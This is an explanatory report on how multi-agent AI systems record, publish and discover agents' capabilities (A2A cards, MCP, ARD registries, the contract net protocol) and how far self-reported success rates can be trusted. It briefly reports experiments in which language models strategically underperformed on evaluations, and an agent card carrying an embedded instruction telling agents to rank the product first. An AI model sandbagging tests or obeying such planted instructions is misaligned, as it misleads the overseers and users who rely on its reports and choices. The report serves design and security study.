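# How multi-agent AI systems record which agent can do what, and how far agents' own reports can be trusted

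## Background: assigning work among agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share a piece of work. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can plan steps, call tools such as a search engine or a database, and act on the results. The agents in a group usually differ. One may read documents well, while another is connected to the company's accounts. So the system needs an orchestrator to split up the work and decide which agent gets each part, a choice known as routing. The orchestrator may be an AI agent itself or an ordinary program with fixed rules.

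Suppose an orchestrator receives a forty-page supply contract and a request to find every clause that conflicts with the company's purchasing policy. Several agents from different publishers offer contract review. The orchestrator could send the contract to all of them and compare the answers, but it would pay for every review, show a confidential document to every publisher, and still have to judge which review was right. In most cases it has to pick one agent in advance. *VISAGENT* (2026), a design for a voice assistant that passes requests to other agents, starts from the same problem. Agents from independent providers overlap in what they offer, so the platform must choose one before that agent begins any reasoning of its own. The orchestrator has no work to inspect at that point, so it can use only what it or somebody else wrote down earlier. Any stored statement of what an agent can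 do is called a capability record, regardless of who wrote it or on what evidence.

The record matters more when the orchestrator cannot easily check the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, places tasks on a scale of verifiability. Formal code verification is at one end, where an automatic check can settle whether the work is correct, so the delegator hardly needs to trust the agent. Open-ended research is at the other end and requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Contract review seems to lie closer to the research end. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a flagged clause breaks the policy, but someone has to reread the contract to find any clause the agent missed.

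Tomašev and colleagues use the term trust calibration for matching the trust placed in an agent to its true capabilities. This includes the orchestrator's trust in itself, since it can choose to do the task on its own. It can also use a sub-agent whose capabilities it knows fully, an outside agent that has already earned its trust, or an agent it has never worked with. They expect these options to differ in cost and confidence. Trust is hardest to calibrate for the unfamiliar agent, where the orchestrator also relies most on records that other parties wrote.

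### Four meanings of "can do it"

An entry such as "can review supply contracts" may mean any of four things. The agent may have the ability, meaning that it produces a correct review often enough to be useful when given everything it needs. It may have access, meaning that it can reach the contract and the purchasing policy and has the tools to open them. It may have permission, which a working connection to the document store doesn't guarantee, since the company's rules may forbid the agent to read this client's files. Or it may be available, meaning that it is running and has the capacity to finish by the deadline. An agent can have any of these without the others, and the review fails if any is missing.

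Designers of agent networks have begun to build these distinctions into their records. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that deal with each other across organisations, has two separate sets of labels in its registration record. One is a closed list of permission classes, such as the right to read files or fetch pages from a network, tied to a signed credential. The other is an open vocabulary of expertise tags, such as "legal-review". The tags grant no permissions, so an agent tagged "legal-review" still needs the right to read files before it can open one, and having that right is not evidence of legal skill. A requester can use the tags to narrow down the candidates, but is then supposed to verify each candidate's actual capabilities from the credential and from signed lists of its skills and tools.

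Availability should be recorded separately from ability because it changes much faster. *Capability Internet* (Wen, Li and Wu, 2026), which proposes an architecture for networks of agents, splits the record in two. A capability descriptor specifies a behaviour's input and output types, preconditions, effects, some quality attributes and a version number. A live instance describes one provider's current offer of that behaviour, including the address to call, the present state of the service and the lease, which is a reservation under the provider's own rules. Several providers can offer the same behaviour. In the contract case, a descriptor such as "takes a contract and a policy, returns the conflicting clauses" might stay the same for months, while its instances become busy or free from minute to minute.

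To select a provider in this scheme, the coordinator (Wen and colleagues' word for the orchestrator's role) first compares the descriptors with the task, checking types, preconditions, effects and policy. It then looks up the current instances behind the matching descriptors. Availability, capacity, quality, authority and terms of use determine which of those offers it can take up, and the provider still has to agree. If a provider drops out later, the coordinator can assign the step to another instance without redefining the step.

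Keeping the four meanings apart is useful because each failure has a different remedy. If the agent lacks the policy document, the orchestrator can send it. If the agent is busy, the orchestrator can wait, and if the agent lacks permission, the orchestrator can ask whoever owns the files. If the agent lacks the ability, the orchestrator has to find a different agent. Ability is also the hardest of the four to observe. A trial call shows whether an agent is running, and a credential shows what it may read, but one successful review is little evidence of how often the next hundred would succeed.

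### Three sources of a record

The simplest source for a record of what an agent can do is a declaration by the agent or its publisher. Publishers often put such declarations in an agent card, a machine-readable file that lists the agent's skills and how to call it. A declaration takes little effort to make and is available from the day the agent appears, but it may be false, and the usual security measures don't test whether it is true. In *InterSAGE*, for instance, each agent signs its registration record with a private key so that nobody else can create or alter it. The signature shows who wrote the record, but not whether the agent can do a task such as reviewing a contract. Registration in Wen and colleagues' design has much the same limit. The registry, the service that stores and searches records, authenticates the publisher and checks the entry's syntax and compliance with publication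 policy, but these checks don't show whether the agent has the skills it lists.

A measured record comes from giving the agent tasks with known answers and counting how many it gets right. If the tester signs the result and passes it on, it becomes an attestation, a signed statement by another party about how the agent performed. This is usually better evidence than a declaration, provided the tester has no stake in the score, but it covers only the tasks in the test and the version of the agent that took it. Tomašev and colleagues also point to controlled experiments in which language models strategically underperformed on evaluations or detected that they were being evaluated. An agent's score on a test it can recognise may therefore not predict how well it does in ordinary work.

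The remaining source is the orchestrator's own record of how the tasks it assigned turned out. *The Trinity* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a record, though its selector chooses among harnesses (the software and settings around a model) rather than agents from separate publishers. Before work on a task begins, the selector commits to a harness based on the candidates' descriptions, at most ten records of similar earlier tasks, and summaries of each candidate's past performance and cost. After the result passes verification, the system stores the outcome and cost in a memory that holds up to 20,000 records and drops the oldest first.

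*The Trinity* starts with that memory already filled with verified runs from training tasks, presumably because a record that grows only from experience is blank for any candidate that nobody has tried. An orchestrator facing a new agent has to fall back on declarations and tests, even if they may be unreliable. The sources can also be combined, as in *The Trinity*'s selector, which uses both declared descriptions and observed results in the same decision.

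When the orchestrator does combine them, it needs to know where each statement came from. A success rate of 0.90 reported by the publisher means something different from the same rate measured over two hundred test contracts. Wen and colleagues partly address this by keeping a note of origin on fields imported from other catalogues.

### The contract net protocol

Matching tasks to agents is a much older problem than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, called it the connection problem, in which nodes with tasks must find the most appropriate idle nodes to carry them out. Smith's nodes were processors in a network with no shared memory and no central controller. Smith had the nodes negotiate whenever a task came up, rather than keeping a central record of what each node could do. The node that has a task acts as its manager, and the node that carries it out acts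 as the contractor. A node can manage one task while acting as the contractor for another.

The manager starts a negotiation by sending out a brief description of the task, the conditions a node must meet to be eligible, the information a bid must include, and a deadline. Smith's worked example comes from a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 needs signal data, so it announces the task to the whole network. To be eligible, a node must have a sensor and be in area A. A bid must give the node's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.

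Every node that receives the announcement checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against others announced to it. In the sensor example, the nodes prefer the nearest manager. An idle node can then submit a bid that briefly states its relevant capabilities in the form the manager requested. Node 42 replies with its position and a list of three sensors, two of type S and one of type T. Bids are binding, so a node cannot back out if it wins.

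The award completes the agreement. The manager ranks bids as they arrive and can award the contract as soon as it finds one satisfactory. If the deadline passes without an award, it may take the best bid so far or announce the task again. Node 25 awards the contract to node 42 and names the two type S sensors it must use. The contractor then sends reports to the manager. It may also divide the task and announce the pieces itself, becoming a manager in turn. A manager can skip the negotiation and send the award directly if it already knows exactly which node is suitable, which depends on something very like a capability record.

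Smith had already noticed some of the ambiguity in "can do it". If an announcement draws no bids, the manager cannot tell whether the nodes are incapable of the task or have other reasons for not bidding. Smith therefore added an immediate reply in which a node gives its reason: it is occupied, it does not meet the conditions, or it ranks other tasks higher. If every node is occupied, the manager can try again later, and if none meets the conditions, it may relax them. A bidder can also state that it needs a particular procedure, and the manager can send that procedure with the award. The manager can supply only what fits in a message, so a node that lacks a sensor cannot get one this way.

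The protocol does not check bids, so node 25 simply accepts node 42's list of sensors. Davis and Smith (1981) state the assumption behind this in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*. They describe cooperation as "benevolent problem solving behavior" among systems that are perfectly willing to accommodate one another, and they contrast it with arrangements that force a compromise between parties whose aims may conflict. The assumption is reasonable for a network that one team builds for one purpose, because the team would have no reason to program a node to report sensors it doesn't have.

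It is less reasonable when the bidders belong to different owners. Sandholm (1993) noted that the agents in the original application were "totally cooperative" and that the protocol had no formal model of how an agent should decide what to bid. Sandholm supplied one for dispatch centres of different transport companies, which trade deliveries among themselves. Each centre works out how much a delivery would add to its costs and offers to take it on at that price. A centre that underestimates its costs may itself lose money on the delivery. In contract review, a similar mistake is more likely to hurt the client, who relied on a review that missed something.

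The protocol assumes that agents judge their own abilities accurately, as well as report them honestly. A node that reports its sensor type is reading off a stored fact, but an agent that reports its success rate on supply contracts is making a forecast, and it can be sincere and badly wrong. Davis and Smith's analogy allows for such mistakes. In it, a human expert describes a task to a group of colleagues, and one of them volunteers if he "believes he is capable" of it. A sensor node is rarely mistaken in this way, but a language model may be, and Tomašev and colleagues describe current models as prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong.

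### Transactive memory

The contract net collects its information again for each task. People who have worked or lived together for a long time mostly skip this step because they remember who is good at what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues developed the idea of transactive memory in the mid-1980s to describe this. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) defines it as "a shared system for encoding, storing, and retrieving information". Each member knows some things in detail and has a rough idea of what the others know. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) explains that, in a group, encoding means learning who has which expertise, storage means staying aware of this, and retrieval means getting information through the right member.

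Wegner and colleagues compared transactive memory to computers that share their separate memories. Each computer keeps a directory that briefly records what the others contain, and the sharing is only as reliable as the directories are up to date. In a group of AI agents, transactive memory is the shared knowledge of which member knows or does what, and capability records are one way to write that knowledge down.

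### The running example

Three agents, A, B and C, offer to review the supply contract. Each has a claimed success rate for tasks of this kind and a true success rate, which is the share of such reviews it would get right over a long run.

| Agent | Claimed success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.72 |

All three agents can open the contract and the purchasing policy, have permission to read them, and are free to start, so the only relevant difference is ability. Overclaiming means reporting a higher chance of success than the true one, whether by mistake or on purpose. Agent B clearly overclaims, Agent A overclaims slightly, and Agent C underclaims slightly. The orchestrator has never worked with any of them and has no test results, so it can only compare their claimed success rates.

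## Writing the entry: what a capability description states and omits

Agents A, B and C each claim a success rate, but the common formats for describing agents have no field for one, so publishers who want to state it have to use free text. One format with wide industry backing is the agent card of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google launched A2A in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could pass tasks to each other. Version 1.0, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as the first stable specification, followed in March 2026.

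An agent card is a JSON file, meaning plain text arranged as named fields and values. The publisher usually places it at a fixed address on its own website, where an orchestrator can read it before sending any work. Agent B's card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Agent B",
  "description": "Reviews supply contracts with 95% accuracy.",
  "version": "3.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
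      "url": "(agent B's address)",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "contract-review",
      "name": "Supply contract review",
      "description": "Finds every clause that conflicts with a policy.",
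      "tags": ["legal", "contracts", "purchasing"],
      "examples": ["Which clauses break our purchasing policy?"]
    }
  ]
}
```

### The fields of an A2A card

Agent B's card has the eight fields that version 1.0 requires, most of which describe how to reach the agent and exchange data with it. The list of supported interfaces gives the addresses where the agent accepts requests, in order of preference, with the message format and protocol version for each. The default input and output modes are file types, here PDF for input and plain text for output. The publisher assigns the agent's version number.

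The "capabilities" field has a misleading name, because it covers optional protocol features rather than skills. For example, it shows whether the agent can stream partial results or send a notification when a long task changes state. A caller can catch a false entry in this field the first time it tries to use the feature.

The orchestrator's choice of agent depends mainly on the skills list. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data types, each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and a set of tags. It may also have example requests and its own file types and security requirements. Publishers word the description, tags and examples as they like, so two of them can use the tag "contracts" for different work. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, calls the examples "closer to product copy than to documentation". In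 the second part of the guide, Ghumare adds that the protocol doesn't define what skills mean, so developers must either have a language model match tasks to skills or write a routing table themselves.

The Google Cloud reference describes skills as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at". This is the closest the format comes to giving a success rate, but the phrase is too loose to distinguish between the candidates. It applies even to Agent B, which gets 55 of every 100 reviews right.

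*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists six optional fields: the provider, a link to documentation, an icon, two fields on authentication, and signatures. To sign a card, the publisher converts it to a standard form, so that spacing and field order make no difference, and computes a signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect later changes to the text, but the claims in a signed card may still be false.

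Some publishers put performance figures in the free text. Among 310 valid cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected from the public internet, one advertised "94.7% accuracy" in its description. The format has no field for which tasks such a figure covers, who measured it or when. The same description contained an instruction for agents to make the product their top recommendation, and both of the study's annotators labelled the card malicious.

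### MCP tools and ARD entries

The Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, connects agents to tools, which are functions such as a weather lookup. A tool's entry has a name, a description and a schema that defines the expected input. It may also have a display title, a schema for the output, and annotations about the tool's behaviour. A schema is stricter than free text. A schema for contract review could require a contract and a policy as input and a list of clause numbers as output. A program could then reject any reply in another form. However, a list that missed half of the clauses that conflict with the policy would still fit the schema.

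The annotations mostly concern side effects, such as whether a tool only reads data or may also delete it. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from servers they don't trust. The project instead decided to call every annotation a hint, require clients to treat hints as untrusted by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

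*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found faults in free-text descriptions of MCP servers throughout the ecosystem and sorted them into 18 kinds, covering accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness. Servers whose descriptions met the study's standard were selected 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. A publisher can therefore get a server selected more often by improving its description without changing the tool.

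Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a format for catalogue entries that help clients find agents, tools and other callable services. The *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) is still a proposal, at version 0.91. Buytaert's *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery* shows a live entry for a blog's search function. It has an identifier, a display name, a type, a link to the technical description, a sentence on what the search does, and five sample queries such as "Find posts about the future of Drupal". A sample weather entry from AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project for connecting agents, has short capability names ("WeatherTool", "ForecastTool") instead of a descriptive sentence. An optional trust section can hold attestations, but these concern identity and compliance rather than how well the resource performs.

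| | A2A agent card | MCP tool | ARD entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Free text and tags | Free text | Free text or capability names |
| How to call it | Addresses, message formats, file types | Input schema, optional output schema | Link to a technical description |
| Sample requests | Optional | No field | Usually two to five |
| Success rate | No field | No field | No field |
| Conditions that lower it | No field | No field | No field |
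| Evidence for it | No field | No field | No field |
| Expiry date for the claim | No field | No field | No field |

### Success rate, conditions, evidence and expiry

Mittal (2026) likewise complains in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that A2A and MCP entries state that a capability is present but not how often a call will succeed. Agents A and B could publish identical descriptions of contract review even if A is far more reliable.

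A success rate alone is incomplete because it can vary with the input. An agent may be reliable on a five-page contract but lose track of cross-references in a forty-page one. The entry should also include the evidence behind the rate.

The claim also needs an expiry date because of drift, a change in an agent's ability that its record does not show. A publisher can replace the language model behind an agent and leave the card unchanged. The card's version number helps only if the publisher updates it. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets clients cache a list of tools, but even a newly fetched list can contain an outdated claim.

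Adding more fields doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes a much longer profile that covers price, uptime, response time, data protection and rules for delegation. It rates support for each capability as native, emulated, partial or none. The value "none" lets a reader tell a capability that the agent lacks from one that nobody has assessed. The profile can also include an attestation with a link to evidence and an expiry date. But the profile has no field for how often the agent's output is correct, and an agent with native support for a feature may still use it badly.

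### Mittal's probabilistic descriptor

Mittal proposes a small set of extra fields for each skill. In the paper's example, an agent summarises indemnification clauses, the parts of a contract that settle who covers whose losses. The descriptor lists the agent's reliability as about 0.91, along with the benchmark used and its size and date. It also notes that accuracy falls on inputs longer than roughly 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The last fields give the version of the underlying system and a thirty-day limit on the claim. If the publisher changes the underlying system sooner, the old evidence expires and the agent needs a new test.

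The most important field in this design is the evidence, which Mittal calls provenance. Anyone can type 0.91 into a card, but it is harder to fake a result on a named test that other people can repeat. The sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for authenticating agents, shows what such evidence could look like. It lists an overall score of 0.785 on the AgentBench benchmark, with a link to the report and a digital fingerprint of the test data. It also lists four component scores, from 0.68 for operating-system tasks to 0.89 for lateral thinking. The overall score is their average, so an orchestrator with an operating-system task should look at the 0.68.

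Mittal intends the fields to be added to existing formats. In A2A, they could go in an extension, a block that the card's format already allows for additions and that older software can ignore. In MCP, Mittal would put them in the annotations, which are untrusted by default under the protocol's rules. ARD entries can use terms from outside vocabularies, so publishers could add a success rate without waiting for a new version of ARD. Mittal did not publish a schema or test the descriptor in a live network, so it is unknown whether publishers would fill it in accurately.

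### Prakash's claim types

A success rate should also carry a label that shows who produced it. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, adds such a label to the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), Prakash's own protocol for passing tasks between agents. Each quality score gets one of four claim types:

- **Self-claimed:** the agent reports the score, and nobody else has checked it.
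- **Observed at run time:** the LDP software calculates the score from the agent's recent calls, giving newer ones more weight.
- **Attested by an issuer:** a trusted third party, such as an organisation's evaluation service, has verified the score. The entry must identify the issuer and show how recent the check is.
- **Externally benchmarked:** an outside service has tested the agent on a standard set of tasks.

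The label applies to one skill at a time, so an agent may have a benchmarked score for writing code and only a self-claimed score for creative writing. Prakash would give a self-claimed 0.95 for reasoning less weight than an externally benchmarked 0.85, but offers no formula for how much less. An orchestrator could instead ignore self-claimed scores, which Prakash recommends as protection against inflated claims. In the contract example, that rule would leave no scores to compare, because A, B and C have only self-claimed ones.

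A publisher that writes its own entry can falsely label its own figure as externally benchmarked, and Prakash leaves signatures for claims and rules for their expiry to future work. For agent cards, *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, suggests having a third party sign a statement that links one skill, the agent's identity, the signing key and a validity period. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed extension to both A2A and MCP, makes a simpler distinction than Prakash, treating an agent's statement about its own capability as weakly grounded and a third party's measurement as strongly grounded.

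### Agent B's entry in full

Suppose agent B's publisher had to support the 95% figure with a descriptor that combines Mittal's fields with Prakash's label. The field names here are illustrative:

```json
{
  "skill": "contract-review",
  "success_rate": 0.95,
  "claim_type": "self_claimed",
  "evidence": {
    "test": "Publisher's own supply contracts",
    "reviews": 40,
    "correct": 38,
    "date": "2026-11-20"
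  },
  "conditions": "Tested only on contracts up to 8,000 tokens",
  "agent_version": "3.2.0",
  "expires": "2026-12-20"
}
```

Every line of this card could be true even though B gets only 55% of reviews like the orchestrator's right. A forty-page contract with 500 words on a page has 20,000 words, or roughly 27,000 tokens, more than three times the longest contract in the test. The publisher tested B on shorter contracts, which made the task easier, and left the length limit out of the card.

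With 38 correct reviews out of 40, a 95% confidence interval for B's success rate on short contracts runs from about 0.83 to 0.99. That is well above 0.55, so chance in a small test would not explain the gap. The orchestrator would have good evidence that B can handle short contracts but none about long ones. It could split the contract into shorter pieces, but B might then miss a conflict between clauses in different pieces.

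A dishonest publisher could invent the forty reviews as easily as the 95%. The descriptor would at least make the claim specific enough to test, because the orchestrator could ask for the contracts and run B on them again. The plain card gives the orchestrator only the percentage.

### Detail and adoption

More detailed entries are useful only if publishers write them. Mittal cites OWL-S, a formal language from the 2000s for describing web services, as a warning. An OWL-S description set out what a service did, how it worked and how to call it, including its required conditions and its effects. In principle, software could then find and combine services by logical reasoning. But publishers had to write all this for each service, and Mittal says that OWL-S and similar languages "demanded so much formality that they were never adopted at scale". Mittal gives no figures, and formality may not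 have been the only obstacle. A publisher also gains little from a detailed description until enough clients can read it.

Even the plain A2A card is still rare on the public web, although the Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organisations supported A2A. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, probed 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces and found only 65 providers serving a card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected their 310 valid cards from a probe of 36.1 million domains. Both counts miss cards that companies use only internally, so they understate the format's use. Still, it is hard to argue for many more required fields when so few public cards exist.

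Mittal's descriptor avoids most of the formality of OWL-S, but its main burden is the testing needed to support its fields. If a lawyer needs two hours to find every conflict in a test contract, forty contracts take eighty hours before agent B reviews any of them. The tests recur every thirty days and after each change to the underlying system, though later tests can reuse the lawyer's answers. A large publisher with one popular agent may be willing to do this work, but a small publisher with twenty skills probably won't be.

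Mittal makes the fields optional and has callers treat an agent without them cautiously. This lets the format spread gradually, but publishers have a reason to pay for tests only if many orchestrators send less work to agents that leave the fields blank. Publishers could start with the fields that take the least effort to fill in. A publisher that has run any test already has its date, its size and the kind of input it used, and one that has run none can label its figure as self-claimed. For the forty-page contract, the most useful line in agent B's descriptor is the 8,000-token limit, which the publisher could have added to the card with almost no effort.

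## Finding candidates: registries and search

An orchestrator has to find an agent's description before it can evaluate it. The simplest method is a fixed list, where a developer writes the addresses of a few agents into a configuration file and the orchestrator uses only those. This suits a company with five agents of its own, because the developer knows what each one does and outsiders can't add agents to the list. But the orchestrator will never find an outside agent, even one that reviews contracts better than any agent on the list.

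A second arrangement puts every agent's description into the orchestrator's prompt and lets a language model pick an agent for each task. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) calls this description-driven orchestration and gives Google's Agent Development Kit as an example. Adding an agent takes only a new description. However, the model has to read all the descriptions for every request, so each new agent increases the computation each request needs.

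A central registry moves the descriptions out of the prompt and into a store run by one operator. APIs.io, a catalogue of programming interfaces, opened one in September 2026 for agents that call those interfaces. *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) explains that an agent registers by sending the address of its card. The registry then checks that the card states a protocol version and that two other fields have the right data type. It fetches each card again every night and marks a registration dead after three failures in a row. A single operator can remove a fraudulent entry for everyone, but it also decides who gets listed and who ranks first.

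In a federated arrangement, publishers keep their descriptions on their own websites, and any number of registries can crawl them, much as search engines crawl web pages. ARD, a draft specification that covers both search and the format of entries, takes this approach. Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft and GitHub, published it in June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*.

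### One search through ARD

Suppose agent B's publisher owns the domain agent-b.example. The publisher places a catalog, a file that lists its agents and tools, at a fixed address on that domain. Agent B's entry has an identifier that includes the domain, such as `urn:air:agent-b.example:legal:contract-review`. It also gives the resource type (here an A2A agent card) and the card's address.

A registry finds the file by crawling. Agent Finder, a documentation site for an earlier draft, tells registries to extract the domain from each identifier and verify the publisher's authority over it before indexing the entry. The registry then builds an index from the descriptions and sample queries.

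The orchestrator can now send a search request in ordinary language:

```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "find supply contract clauses that break our purchasing policy",
    "filter": { "type": ["application/a2a-agent-card+json"] }
  },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 5
}
```

This format comes from the May 2026 draft of the *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026). The filter limits results to A2A agents, and the page size limits them to five. The registry returns matching entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100. Because the orchestrator asked for referrals, the reply can also list other registries for it to try.

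If the orchestrator chooses agent B, it checks the publisher's identity, downloads the card and contacts the agent over A2A. The registry has no part in the work. Google's announcement of ARD describes the same handover, in which the registry passes on the trust information and the two sides then connect directly.

The relevance score measures only how well an agent's entry matches the query. If a search returns agent B with a score of 95, that score is easy to confuse with the agent's claimed success rate of 95%. Bu and colleagues forbid orchestrators from treating the relevance score as a rating of trust or safety.

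Filters might separate the candidates better. The draft allows filtering on any field in an entry, including fields that publishers invent. If publishers adopted Prakash's claim types, an orchestrator could request only entries whose success rates are labelled as externally benchmarked. But a registry may refuse a filter it doesn't support, and an entry with a false label would still pass the filter.

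### What domain ownership verifies

The domain check ties an entry to whoever controls a web address, but it is not evidence of the agent's skill. A stranger can't publish an agent under a well-known law firm's domain without gaining control of that domain or finding a way around the check. This is useful if the orchestrator already has a reason to trust the firm. It is much less useful for a domain like agent-b.example, which anyone could have bought recently.

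Sometimes the domain doesn't identify the publisher either. One sample entry in the draft by Bu and colleagues is for a solo developer's agent that runs on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and software. Its identifier starts with Hugging Face's domain, followed by the developer's account name. The domain check therefore identifies only Hugging Face, and the orchestrator has to rely on the platform to know who holds the account.

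Publishers can also sign the trust information in a catalog. The client fetches the key for checking the signature from an identity address. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, from specification.website, points out that anyone who can alter both that address and the catalog can forge an entry that passes the check. A publisher that keeps both on one web server therefore gains little protection against an intruder on that server.

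### The MCP Registry, the AGNTCY Agent Directory and the NANDA index

Three other projects divide publishing, checking and searching differently. The MCP Registry is the official central list of servers for the Model Context Protocol. It holds descriptions and installation details, while the software itself is hosted on sites such as npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages.

The AGNTCY Agent Directory is a network of nodes without a central operator. It derives each record's address from the record's content, so changing the content changes the address. The nodes share a distributed hash table, a lookup table spread over many computers, to find which nodes hold records for a given skill. AGNTCY presents the directory as a layer underneath ARD rather than a competitor, with ARD defining how clients search and the directory handling storage, routing and signing.

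The NANDA index, which began at the MIT Media Lab, maps an agent's name to a short signed record that points to a longer description on another server.

| | MCP Registry | AGNTCY Agent Directory | NANDA index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Anyone who controls the GitHub account or domain in the server's name | Anyone who runs a node or can use one | Anyone who registers a name, directly or through an organisation's registry |
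| Checks on an entry | Control of the name, format, link to the software package | Format, content address, signature if present | Signatures on the address record and the description |
| Who runs the search | The registry offers a basic search and leaves the rest to other catalogues | Each node searches its own records and finds others by skill | The index looks up names, and separate services search descriptions |

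None of these checks involves giving the agent a task. NANDA's design comes closest to recording ability, because an agent's description can include a third party's signed claim about what the agent can do. The orchestrator still has to decide whether to trust the signer. Where separate catalogues do the searching (last row of the table), each can rank the same entries by its own method, so agent A could come first in one and tenth in another.

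### Matchmakers, brokers and the directory facilitator

Researchers in the 1990s studied the same choices under the name of middle agents. A matchmaker kept a list of advertised services and told the requester which agents fitted, leaving the requester to contact one. A broker passed the request on and returned the answer, so the requester didn't need to know which agent had done the work. ARD registries are matchmakers, while an orchestrator acts as a broker for its user. In the early 2000s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, specified a "yellow pages" service called the directory facilitator. Agents registered their services with it, other agents searched it, and facilitators could register with one another so that a search spread from one to the next. FIPA acknowledged that the facilitator could not guarantee that a registration was accurate, and that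 an agent could refuse to provide a service it had advertised.

### Adoption and conformance

An orchestrator that relied on ARD alone would have found very little in the summer of 2026. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) reports that a probe of 37,751 reachable domains found nine publishers with a catalog. None of the nine conformed fully to both ARD and the underlying catalog format, though four passed ARD's official test. Two of the five that failed had used the identifier prefix that an earlier draft prescribed. API Evangelist also checked 127 domains belonging to the eleven companies that contributed to ARD and found a catalog at only two of the companies, Hugging Face and Cisco.

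Federation existed mostly in theory at that point. The probe covered four reference registries, and every referral they returned led to another index run by the same operator.

Publishing a catalog doesn't guarantee that a registry will use it either. *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider* (2026) describes a site that published nine entries under version 0.91. Its firewall at first blocked clients that didn't look like web browsers, including the registries the catalog was meant for. On 23 September 2026 one registry listed the site, but with entries the registry had written itself. An orchestrator using that registry would have read a third party's summary instead of the publisher's own claims.

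More sites may now add the file. *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, September 2026) reports that version 13.5 of Lighthouse, Google's tool for checking web pages, tests for ARD. Site owners who have never heard of ARD may see it in their results.

A2A agent cards are more common, but it is hard to tell how many follow the specification. In mid-September, *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* counted 160 conformant cards out of 226, or 71%. Of the 56 that clearly failed, 53 lacked a field for the protocol version. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an undated page from the same catalogue, reports 258 conformant cards out of 421, or 61%. It also lists 36 cards still at an old address that current clients don't check.

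These percentages probably don't measure conformance to version 1.0. The undated page treats a field called "supportedInterfaces" as an error, although version 1.0 requires it. The field holds a list of transports, which Ghumare notes replaced the card's single address in the new version. The check for a protocol version may have a similar fault, since version 1.0 puts the version number inside that list. Agent B's card has all the required fields but could fail both checks.

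A catalogue can also count cards that current clients cannot read. *The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026) reports that when APIs.io tried the official version 1.0 client on its own card, which the catalogue had been counting, the client rejected it. The card followed version 0.3 and listed two ways of logging in under one security scheme, but the client accepts only one. The share of public cards that a current client can read is therefore unknown, and the only sure test is to open each card with such a client.

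### Enrich-Retrieve-Rank

Large companies already have too many candidates. Amazon has a registry with more than 500 entries each for models, agents, tools and skills. Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026), in *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, describe the search system Amazon built for it, which selects candidates without calling any of them.

The first step, enrichment, happens once, when an entry joins the registry. A language model rewrites the publisher's description into five fields: a summary, a description that starts with an action verb, distinguishing keywords, examples of suitable requests and examples of unsuitable ones. For contract review, an unsuitable request might be "draft a new supply contract".

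The second step, retrieval, happens when a query arrives. The system compares the query with every enriched entry and keeps the 15 or 25 best matches. It can use BM25, a standard formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. It can also use embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Embeddings can match "agreement" with "contract", which BM25 treats as unrelated words.

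In the last step a language model reads the short list and scores each candidate. The final ranking is a weighted sum:

score = 0.50 × model's score + 0.30 × quality + 0.15 × intent + 0.05 × BM25 score

Quality is a trust score stored with the entry. Intent measures whether the tags that the candidate's publisher chose match the kind of capability the query requires. Public registries lack the data for both, so the public tests used only the model's score and BM25, in the same ten-to-one ratio.

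Sorathiya and colleagues compared the pipeline with a prompt that contained the whole registry. They measured how often each method ranked a correct tool first on 100 queries from ToolRet, a public benchmark for tool search. With 10 tools in the registry, the prompt did so 85% of the time and the pipeline 81%. With 7,278 tools, the prompt fell to 12% and the pipeline to 39%. The margin of error on 100 queries is about ten percentage points, so only the difference with the larger registry is clear.

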